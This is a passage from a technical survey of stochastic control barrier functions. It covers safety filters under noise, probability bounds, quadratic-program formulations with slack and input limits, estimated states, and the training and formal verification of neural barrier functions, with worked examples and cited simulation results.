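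If even the mean is unknown, the designer can record disturbances and work from the sample. One version averages over the recorded values and adds a margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality. Another, the scenario approach, requires an input that satisfies the condition under every recorded disturbance. Because the sample might be unrepresentative, the exit probability is below the stated level only with some confidence over the draw of the sample. In the paper's simulation, each step has 99 per cent confidence, and a simple way of combining the steps gives 80 per cent confidence over 20 steps.

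That simulation sends a four-legged robot down a corridor one metre wide, with h = 0.25 − y², where y is the sideways distance from the centre line in metres. With δ = 0.1, the theory guarantees only that at least 12 per cent of runs stay safe for 20 steps. Every method kept a far larger share of its 400 runs safe. The methods differ more in how much noise they tolerate before no input satisfies the condition. This happened at a standard deviation of 0.13 metres per step with Hoeffding's inequality, 0.16 with Cantelli's and 0.21 with the scenario approach. But the scenario filter took about 80 milliseconds to compute an input, against 4 for the others.

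The paper also reports a test on a Unitree GO2 robot, which had to cross a sideways-sloping ramp covered with slippery plates. With a filter that ignored the disturbance, the robot regularly slid out of the safe set. The Hoeffding version, which used data from 5,000 earlier steps, kept the robot inside in four out of five runs. Five runs are too few to check a probability, but they show that the correction matters on hardware.

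Neither the average condition nor the per-step condition gives a useful guarantee over an infinite horizon, because a^K and (1 − δ)^K both go to zero as K grows. Under Gaussian noise in every direction, the state will eventually leave a bounded safe set, even with unlimited inputs, because the chance of leaving at each step is at least some fixed positive number.

The chance of leaving the safe set at each step may be extremely small. In the corridor with noise of 0.03 metres, it is below 10⁻⁶¹ for a robot that always aims for the centre line, so an eventual exit has no practical importance. The argument that an exit is certain also requires the safe set to be bounded. If the set is a half-line and the inputs are unlimited, the filter can move the state a little further from the boundary at each step, so that the risks add up to a finite total and the state has a positive chance of never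 leaving. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* states that unbounded noise always forces an exit, which is false in this case.

In some tasks, the system has to stay safe only until it reaches its target. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a converse result for such tasks with no time limit. If the true probability of reaching the target safely is strictly above the required level from every starting state, then some polynomial barrier function certifies that the system meets that level. The theorem requires a bounded safe set, a bounded region that contains every possible next state, and noise spread smoothly enough that the next state is very unlikely to fall in any given very small region. Gaussian noise fails the second requirement. Where the theorem applies, a failed search for a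 barrier function means that the polynomial was too simple or that the probability is not strictly above the required level from every starting state.

### Tighter bounds and what they assume

Wang and colleagues remove the exponential decay with time by using a stricter stochastic CBF condition, m_h ≥ 0, which means h may not fall on average at all. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least h(x₀)/M. This condition is difficult to meet everywhere. Suppose the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1 and h = 1 − x². At the centre, the drift of h is −σ² whatever the input, so no input satisfies the condition. The same happens on any bounded safe set with noise in every direction, because h has a maximum somewhere inside and random motion away from a maximum can only lower h.

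The experiments by Wang and colleagues support the more limited claim that the new condition works better than the reciprocal condition when actuators are weak. They simulated a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead, with 20 runs per case. With no limit on the input, 18 runs stayed safe under the reciprocal condition and 14 under the new one. In theory, all 20 should stay safe under the reciprocal condition, and the two failures presumably come from the simulation's finite time step. When they capped braking at half the acceleration of gravity, only 5 runs stayed safe under the reciprocal condition and 13 under the new one. The bound h(x₀)/M is uninformative for this example because the gap between the cars has no upper limit, which makes M infinite.

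They also extend the method to barriers of high relative degree by multiplying together one such ratio for each time derivative. They test it on a vehicle that moves at constant speed and must steer to stay within a disc. In 1,000 simulated runs at each noise level, their filter kept the vehicle safe more often than a high-order zeroing filter did. But whenever the vehicle points straight towards or away from the centre, steering has no effect on the condition and the condition fails, so the theorem does not cover these runs either.

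Nishimura and Hoshino impose a condition only in a strip next to the boundary, which is why it can hold with bounded inputs. Inside the strip they require

m_h ≥ ½λσ_h²

for a positive constant λ. By Itô's formula, e^(−λh) then has no upward drift. It equals 1 at the boundary, so from depth h the chance of reaching the boundary before leaving the strip on the inner side is at most e^(−λh). For a point with maximum inward speed U and noise σ, λ is 2U/σ².

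The bound on the risk of an exit falls exponentially with the depth at which the filter starts pushing at full strength. In their example from the previous section, λ is 200 and the filter pushes at full strength only within about 0.01 of the boundary, so each visit carries a risk of up to 14 per cent. Suppose it instead began at a depth of 0.05 and kept pushing until the state was back at 0.06. The risk per visit would then be at most e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent, and the total risk over a thousand visits would be at most 4.5 per cent. A bound on the number of visits thus turns their result into one for a finite horizon. Overestimating the noise also helps, because the exponent is four times as large if the true noise is half the value assumed in the design.

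Cosner, Culbertson and Ames took another route in 2024 with Freedman's inequality, which uses the variance of each step as well as its mean. Suppose that the expected next h is at least a·h, that h never lands more than D below its expected value, and that its variance at each step is at most s². With r = a^K·h(x₀), a standard form of the inequality then gives

P(exit within K steps) ≤ exp(−r² / (2(Ks² + Dr/3))).

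M does not appear in this bound, so h can be a plain distance with no upper limit. In the earlier example with a = 0.99 and h(x₀) = 0.9, setting s = 0.01 and D = 0.05 raises the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 100 steps from 33 to 97 per cent. Over 500 steps the guarantee is 0.03 per cent, worse than the 0.6 per cent from the simple bound, because r has shrunk almost to zero while the variance has kept accumulating. The limit D also rules out Gaussian noise whenever h is linear in the state.

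Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, return to the per-step condition and build h from flat pieces, which makes the condition's probability easy to compute. Each obstacle is then a polyhedron, and the state is clear of an obstacle if it lies on the outer side of at least one face. For each face, only the noise component perpendicular to it matters, and the filter needs just the δ-quantile of that component, the value below which it falls with probability δ. The filter moves the face outwards by that amount and then treats the problem as noise-free. With several obstacles, it divides δ equally among them.

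They compared their filter with two others in the robot corridor, with noise of 0.03 metres and a nominal controller that steers towards a wall. The first enforces the average condition with the bound a^K·h(x₀)/M, in a form that Ryan Cosner and co-authors published in 2023. The second, by Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, applies a condition to an exponential of h in discrete time and works only for Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of 5,000 runs that left the corridor within 20 steps, using one of the second method's three settings.

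| Tolerated exit probability | Average condition | Exponential condition | Piecewise-affine filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | no valid input | 0.24% | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | no valid input | 0.02% | 0.02% |

All three filters keep the failure rate within the tolerance wherever they work. A failure rate far below the tolerance means that the filter interfered more than it needed to. The piecewise-affine filter comes closest to the tolerance, and about half of its remaining gap arises because it reserves risk for both walls when the robot is near only one.

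The average condition fails at 1 and 0.1 per cent because of the noise at the centre line. There h is 0.25, and a single step lowers it on average by 0.03² = 0.0009, whatever the input. So a can be at most 0.9964, and over 20 steps the bound on the exit probability can't be lower than 7 per cent. The actual risk from the centre is far smaller, but it can't be certified with this h.

Teuwen and colleagues also cover noise whose distribution is unknown, by replacing the quantile with one of the lowest values in a recorded sample. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but capturing rare events requires many records. For a single wall and δ = 0.00002, being 99 per cent sure that at least one recorded disturbance falls in the worst 0.002 per cent requires about 230,000 of them. If the noise does not depend on the state, one estimate serves for the whole run, so the confidence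 does not have to be split across the steps.

With a tolerance of 10 per cent over 20 steps and 108,430 recorded disturbances, 3.8 per cent of runs left the corridor, and each input took 1.3 milliseconds to compute. With the scenario approach, none of 500 runs left the corridor, but each input took 390 milliseconds, too slow for a controller that updates every 100 milliseconds. Teuwen and colleagues also tried noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. As the sample grew, the filter could use a less cautious estimate of the quantile, so the exit rate moved closer to the tolerance.

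## Computing the filtered input when there is noise

A filter based on a continuous-time condition usually stays quick to compute when there is noise, because the noise changes the numbers in its quadratic program but not the program's form. The difficulties arise at states where the program has no solution, and between updates.

### One cycle of the filter

At each update, the controller reads the state x and evaluates h, its gradient and its matrix of second derivatives there. From these it works out the row L_g h and a single number b, then solves

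minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to L_g h·u ≥ b.

It applies the solution and holds it until the next update. The choice of safety condition affects only b. Ignoring noise gives

b = −L_f h − α(h).

The zeroing condition with the Itô correction gives

b = −L_f h − ½ tr(σᵀ∇²hσ) − α(h),

and the probability-one condition of So and colleagues gives

b = −L_f h − ½ tr(σᵀ∇²hσ) + σ_h²/h − h²α₃(h).

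If σ depends only on the state, the controller can compute b from x alone. The noise then shifts the flat boundary of the permitted inputs without bending it, so the one-line formula for the noise-free filter still works, with s = L_g h·u_nom − b.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* sets up the program this way. Van Wijk (2023) put the corrected condition into the program in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics*, soon after the refutation of Clark's theorem.

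For example, suppose a point must stay in the unit disc, with h = 1 − |x|². It moves by dx = u dt + 0.2 dW, with independent noise in the two directions. The point is at x = (0.9, 0), and the nominal input (1, 0) pushes it straight toward the edge. Let α(h) = α₃(h) = h. Then h = 0.19, L_f h = 0 and L_g h = (−1.8, 0).

Without noise, the constraint is −1.8u₁ ≥ −0.19, which caps u₁ at 0.106. The second derivatives of h form the matrix −2I, so the Itô correction is ½ × 0.04 × (−4) = −0.08. This tightens the constraint to −1.8u₁ ≥ −0.11 and lowers the cap to 0.061. For the probability-one condition, σ_h² = 1.8² × 0.04 = 0.130, and dividing by h gives 0.682. The constraint becomes −1.8u₁ ≥ 0.08 + 0.682 − 0.007, so u₁ can be at most −0.42 and the point has to move inwards. In all three cases u₂ stays at zero because it has no immediate effect on h here.

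| Condition | Cap on u₁ at (0.9, 0) | Cap on u₁ at (0.99, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring noise | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| With the Itô correction | 0.061 | −0.030 |
| Probability one | −0.42 | −4.0 |

The Itô correction gives little protection by itself, because over a short interval the noise moves the state much further than such a small change in speed does. Starting from (0.9, 0), the finite-horizon bound for the zeroing condition guarantees only a 7 per cent chance of staying in the disc for one second.

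### Noise that grows with the input

Some actuators shake more the harder they push. Suppose the disc system has an extra noise term 0.5u dB, where B is a single Brownian motion independent of W. The Itô correction then contains −0.25‖u‖², and the zeroing constraint at (0.9, 0) is

−1.8u₁ − 0.25‖u‖² ≥ −0.11.

The permitted inputs now fill a disc of radius 3.66 centred on (−3.6, 0). The filter must solve a quadratically constrained program, which is harder than a QP but still convex, so a solver can find the best input reliably. The cap on u₁ barely changes, but u₁ now also has a lower limit of −7.26, below which the noise from a harder inward push would lower h on average. The probability-one condition permits no input, because the extra noise adds 0.81u₁² to σ_h², which becomes 4.3u₁² after division by h and outweighs the benefit of any inward push.

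The program is convex here only because h is concave. If the point had to stay outside the disc, with h = |x|² − 1, the extra term would be +0.25‖u‖². Any sufficiently large input would then satisfy the zeroing condition, even one that pushes the point towards the obstacle, because the noise it creates raises h on average.

When the constraint contains the standard deviation of the noise instead of its variance, it includes ‖u‖ itself, and the problem becomes a second-order cone program, which is also convex. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) obtains the same form for uncertainty that grows with the input but has a known bound. *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2020) limits a probability, which makes the problem non-convex, and then replaces the probability with an upper bound to obtain a quadratically constrained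 program.

Even when noise enters through the actuators, the constraint stays linear in u if the noise's strength does not depend on u. This is the case in Song, Wan and colleagues (2021), *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, where the noise acts through the same matrix as the input.

### Input limits and slack

With one constraint and unlimited inputs, the QP has a solution wherever L_g h is not zero. When physical limits bound the input, it may have no solution even there. In the cruise-control simulation by Wang and colleagues, the reciprocal filter's force peaked at almost 42,000 newtons for a 1,650-kilogram car, about 2.6 times its weight. Their milder condition needed less than 10,000 newtons.

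In van Wijk's advertising example, a firm adjusts its advertising to keep a randomly fluctuating market share below a legal maximum. As the share approaches the maximum, the probability-one condition requires an increasingly negative rate of advertising, but the firm cannot choose a rate below zero.

At such a state the program has no solution and the filter returns no input, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is a slack variable ς ≥ 0, which relaxes the safety constraint at a price:

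minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² + ½ρς², subject to L_g h·u + ς ≥ b.

The input limits stay as hard constraints. This program always has a solution, but the safety guarantee holds only while ς = 0.

The quadratic penalty also leaves some slack when the filter could have met the constraint in full. Without input limits, whenever the nominal input violates the constraint, the slack is

ς = (b − L_g h·u_nom) / (1 + ρ‖L_g h‖²).

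In the disc example with the Itô correction, ρ = 100 gives a slack of 0.005 and lets u₁ rise from 0.061 to 0.064. With ρ = 1, the slack is 0.40 and u₁ is 0.28. So the slack can be positive even when a valid input exists. A penalty proportional to ς instead of ς² keeps the slack at zero in such cases if its weight is large enough. In this example, any weight above 0.52 is enough.

Engineers widely use slack even though it loses the guarantee. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that many barriers combined with actuator limits will sometimes conflict, and that relaxing the program usually gives reasonable behaviour. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the size of the slack to adjust the balance between performance and safety in real time.

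### Where the gradient vanishes

At the centre of the disc the gradient of h is zero, so the input has no immediate effect on h. Without noise, the condition there is 0 ≥ −α(1), which holds. With noise, it is −0.08 ≥ −α(1), which holds for α(h) = h but fails for α(h) = 0.05h.

With α(h) = 0.05h, the filter also behaves badly near the centre, where it intervenes violently even though the point is furthest from danger. At a distance of 0.01 from the centre it requires an inward speed of at least 1.5, and at 0.001 a speed of at least 15. The required direction reverses as the point crosses the centre.

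In *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023) study such jumps for systems without noise, when the filter always picks the smallest safe input. They show that where the jumps occur depends only on the safe set, so choosing another barrier for the same set does not remove them. They also give conditions under which the input stays bounded near a jump and conditions under which it grows without limit.

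A larger α fixes the disc example but not every failure of this kind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) considers linear systems that must stay outside an ellipsoid. If α(h) = γh and an input can hold the system still at the ellipsoid's centre, the condition is feasible throughout the safe set either for every positive γ or for none. When it is infeasible somewhere in the safe set, it is infeasible at some point on the boundary, where α(h) is zero for every γ.

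### Constraints of higher relative degree

Suppose the input is a force on a point of unit mass with position p and velocity v, and the point must stay at p ≥ 0. With h = p, the relative degree is two. A high-order CBF, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, replaces h with a second function:

ψ = ḣ + κh = v + κp.

If ψ never becomes negative, h cannot fall faster than κh and so stays positive. The force does appear in the derivative of ψ, so the filter applies the usual condition to ψ, which gives

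u + 2κv + κ²p ≥ 0.

For a higher relative degree, the designer repeats the step, and the final constraint is still linear in u. The guarantee covers only trajectories that start with both h and ψ at or above zero, so it excludes a point that is already approaching the wall too fast.

Input limits are a particular problem because stopping takes time. Suppose p = 1, v = −3 and the largest available force is 4. The point needs a distance of 9/8 to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. With κ = 4, the constraint is u ≥ 8, and the program correctly has no solution. With κ = 8, the constraint is u ≥ −16, which every available force satisfies, so the program has a solution even though the collision is still unavoidable. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) raises κ from 4 to 8 in simulation when the program first becomes infeasible, and finds that this restores feasibility only temporarily.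 A better remedy is to build the stopping distance into h. *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier that takes the input limits into account, and its slack stayed close to zero in the experiments.

The effect of noise on this construction depends on where the noise enters. If it acts only on the velocity, the position still changes smoothly, so the filter can apply the probability-one condition to ψ. By ordinary calculus, p then stays positive as long as ψ does. If noise also acts on the position, h needs its own correction, and each repetition of the step uses two derivatives of h instead of one. Clark's general construction for such systems, which Song and colleagues use for teams of drones, relies on the refuted zeroing theorem.

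The proof of the finite-probability version by Wang and colleagues also has a gap. If their ratio is 0.9 for both h and its drift, they multiply the two to guarantee an 81 per cent chance of permanent safety. But the proof assumes that h still has no downward drift after conditioning on its drift staying positive forever, and such conditioning can change how h moves. Adding the two failure probabilities avoids that assumption and guarantees an 80 per cent chance, so the guarantee is only slightly weaker when both ratios are high.

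*Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines relative degree in discrete time as the number of steps before an input affects h. If a force changes the next velocity, and that velocity changes the position one step later, the relative degree is two.

### Several constraints at once

A QP can take one linear constraint per barrier, but there may be no input that satisfies all of them, even if each is feasible alone. With unlimited inputs, two constraints conflict only if one is infeasible alone or if their rows L_g h point in exactly opposite directions. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for a safety constraint paired with one that steers the system towards a target.

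The alternative is to merge the barriers h₁ to h_N into one. Their minimum describes the right safe set, but it has corners where two barriers are equal, and the Itô correction needs second derivatives. The log-sum-exp formula rounds the corners off:

h̃ = −(1/λ) ln(e^(−λh₁) + … + e^(−λh_N)).

This function is never above the minimum and is at most (ln N)/λ below it. A state with h̃ ≥ 0 is therefore safe, and a larger λ excludes less of the safe set.

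However, a larger λ makes the corners sharper, which increases the Itô correction. For example, suppose a point moves on a line between walls at −1 and 1, with noise of strength σ = 0.2. The barriers 1 − x and 1 + x are linear and need no correction. As separate constraints with α(h) = h, they permit any speed up to 1 in either direction at the midpoint. The merged barrier has zero slope there, so the input cannot affect the condition, and the correction is −λσ²/2. The condition holds for λ = 10, where it is −0.2 ≥ −0.93, but fails for λ = 100, where it is −2 ≥ −0.99.

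Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, used log-sum-exp to merge the barriers for the two sides of a slit that a disc-shaped body had to pass through while turning. Their filter includes the terms for the curvature of the merged barrier, and all 500 simulated runs stayed safe.

### Between updates

For systems without Brownian noise, the designer can bound how much a continuous-time condition may change between updates and add that bound as a margin. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) does this, including for constraints of high relative degree. Noise makes the margin harder to reduce. In the disc example, increasing the update rate from 100 to 10,000 per second reduces the typical random movement between updates only from 0.02 to 0.002.

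The probability-one filter's correction can push the point out of the disc. When the point is 0.0001 from the edge, the filter commands an inward speed of about 400. If the controller holds that speed for a hundredth of a second, the point travels a distance of 4 and leaves through the far side. This happens whenever the point is within about 0.0002 of the edge at an update.

A condition on the predicted next state prevents this. With an update every hundredth of a second and a = 0.99, the average condition from the previous section becomes

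1 − |x + 0.01u|² − 0.0008 ≥ 0.99h(x).

At (0.9, 0) it caps u₁ at 0.061, the same limit as the continuous-time condition with the Itô correction. It also sets a lower limit of about −180, which rules out inputs that would carry the point across the disc. The constraint is now quadratic in u, but the program stays convex because h is concave.

### Working from an estimated state

So far we have assumed that the controller receives the exact state x. In practice it often receives only noisy measurements. A Kalman filter combines these with the model's predictions to estimate the state and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system can then become unsafe either because the estimate leaves the safe set or because the true state leaves it while the estimate remains inside.

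Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, handle the second risk by shrinking the safe set. They choose a distance that the estimation error stays below throughout the horizon with probability at least 1 − ε. They then subtract from h the largest value it takes within that distance of the boundary. If the estimate stays in the smaller set and the error stays below the chosen distance, the true state is safe. Hence

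P(true state exits) ≤ P(estimate exits the smaller set) + ε.

Clark had used the same construction but required the error to stay within the limit at all future times. A Gaussian error that keeps fluctuating eventually exceeds any limit, so the finite horizon is necessary.

If the error limit in the disc example is 0.05, the amount to subtract is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Once the Kalman filter has settled, the estimate jitters as strongly as the point, so the Itô correction is still −0.08. With the estimate at (0.9, 0), the cap on u₁ falls from 0.061 to 0.007.

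Zhao and colleagues tested their filter on a system that had to stay inside an ellipse. They tuned it to keep 80 of 100 runs safe, while a filter that used the smaller set but did not account for noise kept none safe. An earlier method, based on the average loss in the worst cases, also kept 80 runs safe but took about 2.8 seconds per computation, compared with 46 milliseconds for their filter. They also tested a half-plane as the safe set, but their theorem requires h to have a maximum, so it does not cover that case.

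Lin and Egerstedt put the two risks into a single formula. Let ĥ_k be the expected value of h given the measurements up to step k. At each step their filter requires

E[next h] − β_k·(standard deviation of next h) ≥ a·ĥ_k,

where the expectation and the standard deviation are also conditional on the measurements. For a = 1 and steady noise, their bound is

P(exit within K steps) ≤ exp(−(ĥ₀ − η)²/(2Ks²)) + (K + 1)·exp(−η²/(2τ²)).

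Here s is the typical size of the random changes in ĥ, and τ is the typical difference between h and ĥ. The proof assumes that neither the changes nor the differences have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The threshold η can be any number between zero and ĥ₀. An exit can happen only if ĥ falls to η (the first term) or h is at least η below ĥ at some step (the second term). A larger η increases the first term and decreases the second, so the best choice minimises their sum.

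Suppose the estimate starts 0.5 from a straight wall, and the process and measurement noise both have standard deviation 0.03 per step. Then s = 0.03 and τ is about 0.024. Over 50 steps the best η is about 0.1, which makes the first term 0.17 and the second less than 0.01. By the reflection principle, the true exit probability is below 0.02 even if only noise moves the point, so this bound is as loose as many in the previous section.

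If a is below 1, the threshold must be smaller than a^K·ĥ₀, which makes the bound useless over long horizons. In Lin and Egerstedt's main experiment, a = 0.9 and K = 240, so a^K is about 10⁻¹¹ and the second term alone is far above 1. The evidence for the filter there comes from simulations in which a point had to cross a corridor containing 11 obstacles. They adapted two earlier conditions for comparison and ran each filter 500 times. Each filter constrained the point only with respect to the nearest flat surface.

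| Filter | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Stayed safe, distances estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Egerstedt | 99.0% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Average condition | 69.0% | 100% | 62.2% |
| Per-step probability | 95.8% | 12.6% | 75.8% |

In the last column, the nearest surface was selected using estimated distances instead of true ones. The average condition has the worst safety results because it has no margin for uncertainty. The per-step condition keeps the same margin everywhere, which blocks most routes between the obstacles. Lin and Egerstedt make β_k shrink exponentially as ĥ_k grows, so their filter restricts the point's motion close to an obstacle and lets it move freely elsewhere.

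The per-step filter was also less safe than Lin and Egerstedt's, despite being more restrictive overall. Their explanation is that the per-step filter compares the next h with a times the present h, and the same estimation error affects both, so most of the error cancels when a = 0.9. But for a single fixed surface, the margin they chose would still guarantee about a 99 per cent chance of safety over 240 steps, so switching between surfaces must account for some of the collisions.

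## Learning a barrier function and checking it

So far the designer has written down both h and the dynamics. This is practical for a point in a disc or one car following another, but rarely for a jet with 16 state variables or a system whose dynamics are themselves a neural network. In such cases researchers fit h to examples, usually as a neural network, and must then check whether the result is a barrier function. Training works for fairly large systems, but the proofs described below cover at most six state variables.

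### Training on samples

A neural barrier takes the state as its input and returns one number, h(x). To train it, one samples states across the region of interest, labels them safe or unsafe, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce three penalties. With a small margin ε, an unsafe state costs

max(0, h(x) + ε),

a safe state costs

max(0, ε − h(x)),

and a state that violates the CBF condition costs the amount of the shortfall,

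max(0, −[L_f h + max_u L_g h·u + γh]).

The maximum over u covers the inputs that the actuators allow. Since the expression is linear in u, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed range, so the computer only has to try the corners.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, first train on the labels alone, then gradually raise the weight of the CBF penalty. They also give extra weight to the unsafe states with the highest values of h, because a single unsafe state with a positive h invalidates the guarantee.

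The penalty on safe states rules out the trivial solution of returning −1 everywhere. A network that did this would have an empty safe set, yet it would never give an unsafe state a positive score or violate a condition that applies only where h ≥ 0.

A network can also label every state correctly and still not be a CBF. In the previous section's example, a point is moving towards a wall too fast to stop. Someone labelling the data would probably call its state safe because it has not hit the wall yet. A classifier that gives this state a positive score matches the label, but a filter needs a score that is positive only if the collision can still be avoided. The CBF condition also depends on the gradient of h, which the labels do not constrain.

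One could label a state safe only if some input can still prevent a collision from there. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin et al., 2023) points out that finding all such states requires a reachability calculation, which already yields a CBF and makes the network unnecessary, so practitioners guess the labels instead. If they label too many states safe, no function can bring all three penalties to zero, and training tends to produce a safe set that is too large and violates the CBF condition. If they label too few, the filter may be valid but needlessly restrictive.

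So, Serlin and colleagues avoid the labels by starting from a policy, meaning any fixed rule for choosing the input. Let ρ(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle, negative inside it, and define

h(x₀) = min over t ≥ 0 of ρ(x_t),

where x_t is the path that the policy produces from x₀. This h is non-negative exactly when the policy avoids the obstacles forever. As time passes, the minimum covers less of the path, so h can only rise or stay level. The policy's own input therefore gives ḣ ≥ 0, which is more than the CBF condition requires.

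To train the network, they record runs of length T and fit

h(x₀) = min(lowest ρ during the run, h(x_T)).

A large negative constant also solves this equation, so the researchers discount the future at first and reduce the discount to zero during training. The filter built on the learned function can then serve as the new policy for another round. For two quadcopters with 12 state variables in total, two rounds brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90 per cent below the next best method. In a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, whose nominal controller steered it into a dive towards the ground, the filter kept the jet safe from a much larger set of states than the alternatives did. But the theorem applies to the exact minimum, which the network only approximates. The researchers had not verified any of these networks, and they state that safety is not guaranteed without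 verification.

### When the dynamics are learned too

The CBF penalty uses f and g. If they are unknown, one can train a second network on recordings of the system to predict how its state changes. The filter then uses these predictions, so its guarantee has to account for their errors.

Suppose the true ẋ differs from the prediction by a vector of length at most e(x). The true ḣ then differs from the predicted one by at most ‖∇h‖e(x). If f̂ and ĝ are the learned dynamics, the real system satisfies the CBF condition whenever

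L_f̂ h + L_ĝ h·u ≥ −α(h) + ‖∇h‖e(x).

For the point that must stay below 1, with α(h) = 2h and e = 0.05, the margin lowers the cap on u at x = 0.9 from 0.2 to 0.15. If the real point always moves 0.05 faster than commanded, a nominal controller that keeps pushing forward takes it to 1.025 without the margin, whereas with the margin the point approaches 1 without crossing it.

The filter also needs a margin for error in the noise model. In the earlier example with h = 1 − x², the Itô correction is −0.25 when σ = 0.5. If σ could be as high as 0.6, the filter has to use −0.36. In discrete time, an error of e in the predicted next state changes h by at most Le, where L is the steepest slope of h. Over K steps, this raises the bound on the exit probability by up to KLe/M. With L = M = 1, an error of 0.01 per step raises the bound by up to ten percentage points over ten steps.

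Finding e is the hard part. A designer usually estimates it from held-out recordings, which contain little data about states the system has rarely visited.

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, used a neural network for the dynamics, with Gaussian noise added to its predictions, and a degree-four polynomial for h. To find the polynomial, they divided the safe set into regions and bounded the network's output in each. When the certified probability of safety was below 0.95, they added a control input in the regions where h could fall too much.

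| Learned system | State variables | Certified probability | With added control | Time for first certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.995 | not needed | 5 seconds |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 0.599 | 0.985 | 3.7 hours |
| Two-link arm | 6 | 0.088 | 0.951 | 26 minutes |

Each row is for a network with one hidden layer and uses the division into regions that gave the highest certified probability before control was added. With control, a coarser division for the cart reached 0.998. The figures without control are consistent with a horizon of one step. For the cart, h may lose 0.385 per step on average, so the same barrier would certify nothing after three steps. Adding control reduces this loss to one millionth per step, so the guarantee would hold for thousands of steps. These results apply only to the learned model, since the calculation doesn't account for differences between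 the network and a real pendulum.

### Proving the condition between samples

Training tests the CBF condition at only finitely many states, which is not enough to guarantee safety. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) warn in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* that even with a training loss of zero, the condition may fail almost everywhere else. A proof of safety must show that h is negative at every unsafe state and that the CBF condition holds at every state where h ≥ 0.

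The usual tool is bound propagation, which bounds a network's output over a whole region of states. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed curve, its activation function. Two straight lines can enclose this curve over the range of sums that can occur in the region. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state, one below h and one above it throughout the region. A linear function on a box or a triangle takes its extreme values at the corners, so the final check only requires evaluating these functions there.

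As an example, let relu(y) = max(0, y), a common activation function, and take the tiny network

h(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

for x between −1 and 1. The input to the first neuron is never negative there, so its output is exactly x + 1. The other neuron's input changes sign, and its output lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. Hence h lies between (x + 1)/2 and x + 1. The upper bound reaches 2, although h never exceeds 1. If we split the region at zero, each neuron is either fully on or fully off in each half. The bounds become exact: h = x + 1 on the left and h = 1 on the right.

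Splitting in this way is called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a verifier can also split on a neuron instead of on the states, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. It also describes verifiers that process many such cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

The CBF condition also involves the gradient of h. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and each matrix contains the slopes of that layer's activation functions. One can enclose the slopes between straight lines too, but a product of two uncertain quantities is not linear. Vertovec and colleagues handle this with McCormick's inequality. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, so

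ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right side is linear in a and b. The upper limits of a and b give a similar inequality. The method applies these inequalities to each pair of layers and again to the product of the gradient and the dynamics, which it encloses using a first-order approximation and a bound on its error.

The result is a linear lower bound on the whole CBF expression. If this bound is non-negative throughout a region, the region passes. If the matching upper bound is negative at a state where h is certainly non-negative, that state disproves the barrier. Otherwise, the program splits the region in two along its longest edge and checks each half.

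Wang, Knoedler and colleagues use a version that needs less computation because it treats h, its gradient and the motion as if they could vary independently within each box. This gives looser bounds, so a box may fail the check even though the barrier is valid there. They sample new training states from the boxes that fail and retrain the network.

Vertovec and colleagues tested six noise-free systems with two to four state variables, and all six barriers passed the check across the whole state space. Five of the checks took between 1.7 and 145 seconds on a desktop computer. The sixth took 2,147 seconds and used about three million regions. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that searches for counterexamples to the original nonlinear formula. dReal took 635 seconds on a system that their method finished in 1.7 seconds, and 1,820 seconds on another that their method finished in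 5.8. It ran out of time on two more.

h can be checked exactly when it is a ReLU network, because it is then piecewise linear. It has no gradient where the pieces meet, so *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with corners. It checks each piece that touches the boundary and each place where pieces meet. *SEEV* (2024) adds a training penalty that reduces the number of pieces at the boundary, but still describes higher-dimensional systems as challenging. For smooth activation functions, *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds on the gradient and reports verification success rates of up to 100 per cent on a pendulum, a simple car and a planar quadrotor.

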